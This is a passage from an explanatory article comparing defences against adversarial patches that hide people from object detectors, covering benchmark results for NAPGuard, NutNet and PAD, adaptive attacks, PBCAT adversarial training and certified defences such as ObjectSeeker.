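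Two differences could explain the gap. The benchmark made new patches using 11 detectors, so its dog patches differ in detail from the two in NAPGuard's training set. NAPGuard's own test also reused photographs from the small INRIA collection, so many of the backgrounds had probably appeared in training. The drop on other image collections also suggests that NAPGuard does worse on images unlike those it was trained on.

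The benchmark also measured how different the kinds of patch are, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images, and is zero if their statistics match. For patches built on Faster R-CNN, the distances were:

| | Unconstrained | T-SEA | GAN | Diffusion | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0 | 57 | 149 | 152 | 91 |
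| GAN | 149 | 149 | 0 | 138 | 159 |
| Diffusion | 152 | 155 | 138 | 0 | 156 |

The two unconstrained attacks produce similar patches, so a defence trained on one should work well against the other. The GAN and diffusion patches are very different from both of these and from each other. This fits the idea that a defence needs training examples from each generator.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that the natural-looking patches are farther from clean pictures than the unconstrained patches are. If a defence misses them, it may be because they don't resemble the patches it has learned, not because they look like ordinary photographs. That would help explain why NutNet, which learns only from clean pictures, and PAD, which needs no training on patches, did best on diffusion patches. A patch can also evade defences this way without looking natural. One repeating abstract texture built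 on YOLOv2 was also unlike other patches, and it got past NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO too.

More varied training data helps. The benchmark retrained three defences on its own collection of patches:

| Patch | Segment and Complete | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 70.03 → 76.86 | 72.94 → 78.52 | 78.96 → 85.42 |
| Diffusion | 68.50 → 76.48 | 69.26 → 76.83 | 71.37 → 85.71 |
| Unconstrained, from an attack left out of training | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 52.21 → 73.16 |

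The last row shows that retraining can help against an attack the defence has never seen, although Ad-YOLO barely improved. The GAN and diffusion rows don't test this, because both attacks were in the new training data. More data doesn't always help, either. NAPGuard's AP in the last row fell to 43.85 when its developers' dataset was replaced with an older and smaller one.

### Attackers who know about the defence

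The hiding patches described so far were built to fool a detector with no defence. In an *adaptive* attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the patch to get past both the defence and the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes adaptive attacks on the nine patch removers and concludes that such attacks can largely bypass existing defences.

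Attackers could easily bypass Segment and Complete, and could bypass LGS by making the patch smoother. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, whose random steps make it harder to optimise a patch. PAD was hardly affected.

Jedi and Zmask held up fairly well for a different reason. Jedi detects high entropy and Zmask detects unusually strong responses inside the network. The benchmark found that patches without these properties also hide people less well, so an attacker can evade the defence only with a weaker patch. Generated patches already lose some effectiveness in this way, because the generator limits how noisy they can be.

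PAD's result needs some caution because the benchmark attacked it only indirectly. PAD relies on a large segmentation model that the benchmark couldn't compute gradients through, so the adaptive attack instead optimised the patch to match its surroundings. The failure of that attack doesn't show that a better one would fail, as Hu and Pang's results with different losses illustrate.

### Training the detector on attacks

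Adversarial training changes the detector itself. If θ stands for the detector's weights, x for a picture, y for the correct boxes and δ for the attacker's change, the training goal is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Adversarial training finds a change to the image that causes the largest possible error, then adjusts the detector's weights to reduce that error. It doesn't have to locate the patch, so it adds no separate step for an attacker to fool.

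Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, adapted this to patches and patterned clothing. For each training picture, their method works as follows:

1. It chooses a random position for a patch within every labelled box. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to use the patch to locate the object.
2. It divides the patch into small squares and keeps the half that affect the detector's loss most.
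3. It adds faint noise to the whole picture, changing each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.
4. It adjusts the squares and the noise to increase the loss, then trains the detector on the altered picture with the correct boxes.

The noise helps prepare the detector for attacks that cover a whole garment. It is faint, so it can cover the whole picture and leave the object recognisable. Doubling the patch size instead made the detector much less robust. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

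A Faster R-CNN trained this way reached an AP of 56.4 against the adversarial camouflage that had defeated an ordinary Faster R-CNN in over 99% of simulated tests. Against another clothing pattern, AdvTexture, it reached 60.2, 29.7 points higher than earlier defences. Li and colleagues used strong adaptive attacks, so these figures are more informative than those from tests with old patches.

They are still only indirect evidence about generated dogs, because both patterns cover whole garments and neither depicts an object. In principle, the method should depend less on the choice of generator than NAPGuard does, because it builds new attacks throughout training instead of learning from a fixed set of examples. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. ATOM, which includes a form of it, lost the most accuracy of the three rejection methods.

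### Guarantees that don't depend on the picture

Certified defences are the only ones here that can rule out adaptive attacks, provided the patch meets their assumptions. ObjectSeeker, one of two in the benchmark, divides a picture with vertical and horizontal lines, blanks out one side of each line in turn, and runs the detector on each partly blanked picture. If the blanked area contains the whole patch, the patch can't influence the result. So if the detector finds a person in one of these pictures, no patch in the blanked area could have hidden them. This holds whatever the patch shows, including images from future generators.

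The guarantee holds only up to an assumed maximum size and number of patches, and ObjectSeeker's computing time grows exponentially with that number. A patch in the middle of someone's chest is also hard to handle, because any view that blanks it out also removes much of the person. Li and colleagues write that certified methods so far work only for very small attacks and are slow to run.

The benchmark compared both kinds of defence using T-SEA, with one patch in each picture:

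| Defence | AP on YOLOv3 | AP on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 43.67 |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.50 | 70.63 |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.16 | 71.45 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 84.74 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.92 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 86.12 |

The certified defences do about 13 to 19 points worse than the other three, but these figures come from one known attack. An adaptive attack could lower NutNet's AP sharply, but it couldn't hide any object that a certified defence is guaranteed to find. The certified defences' figures in the table aren't guaranteed either, since they include people the detector found without a proof.

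Both certified defences guarantee only that a patch can't hide an object, not that a reported object is real, so neither would help against a logo that a car's detector mistakes for a sign.
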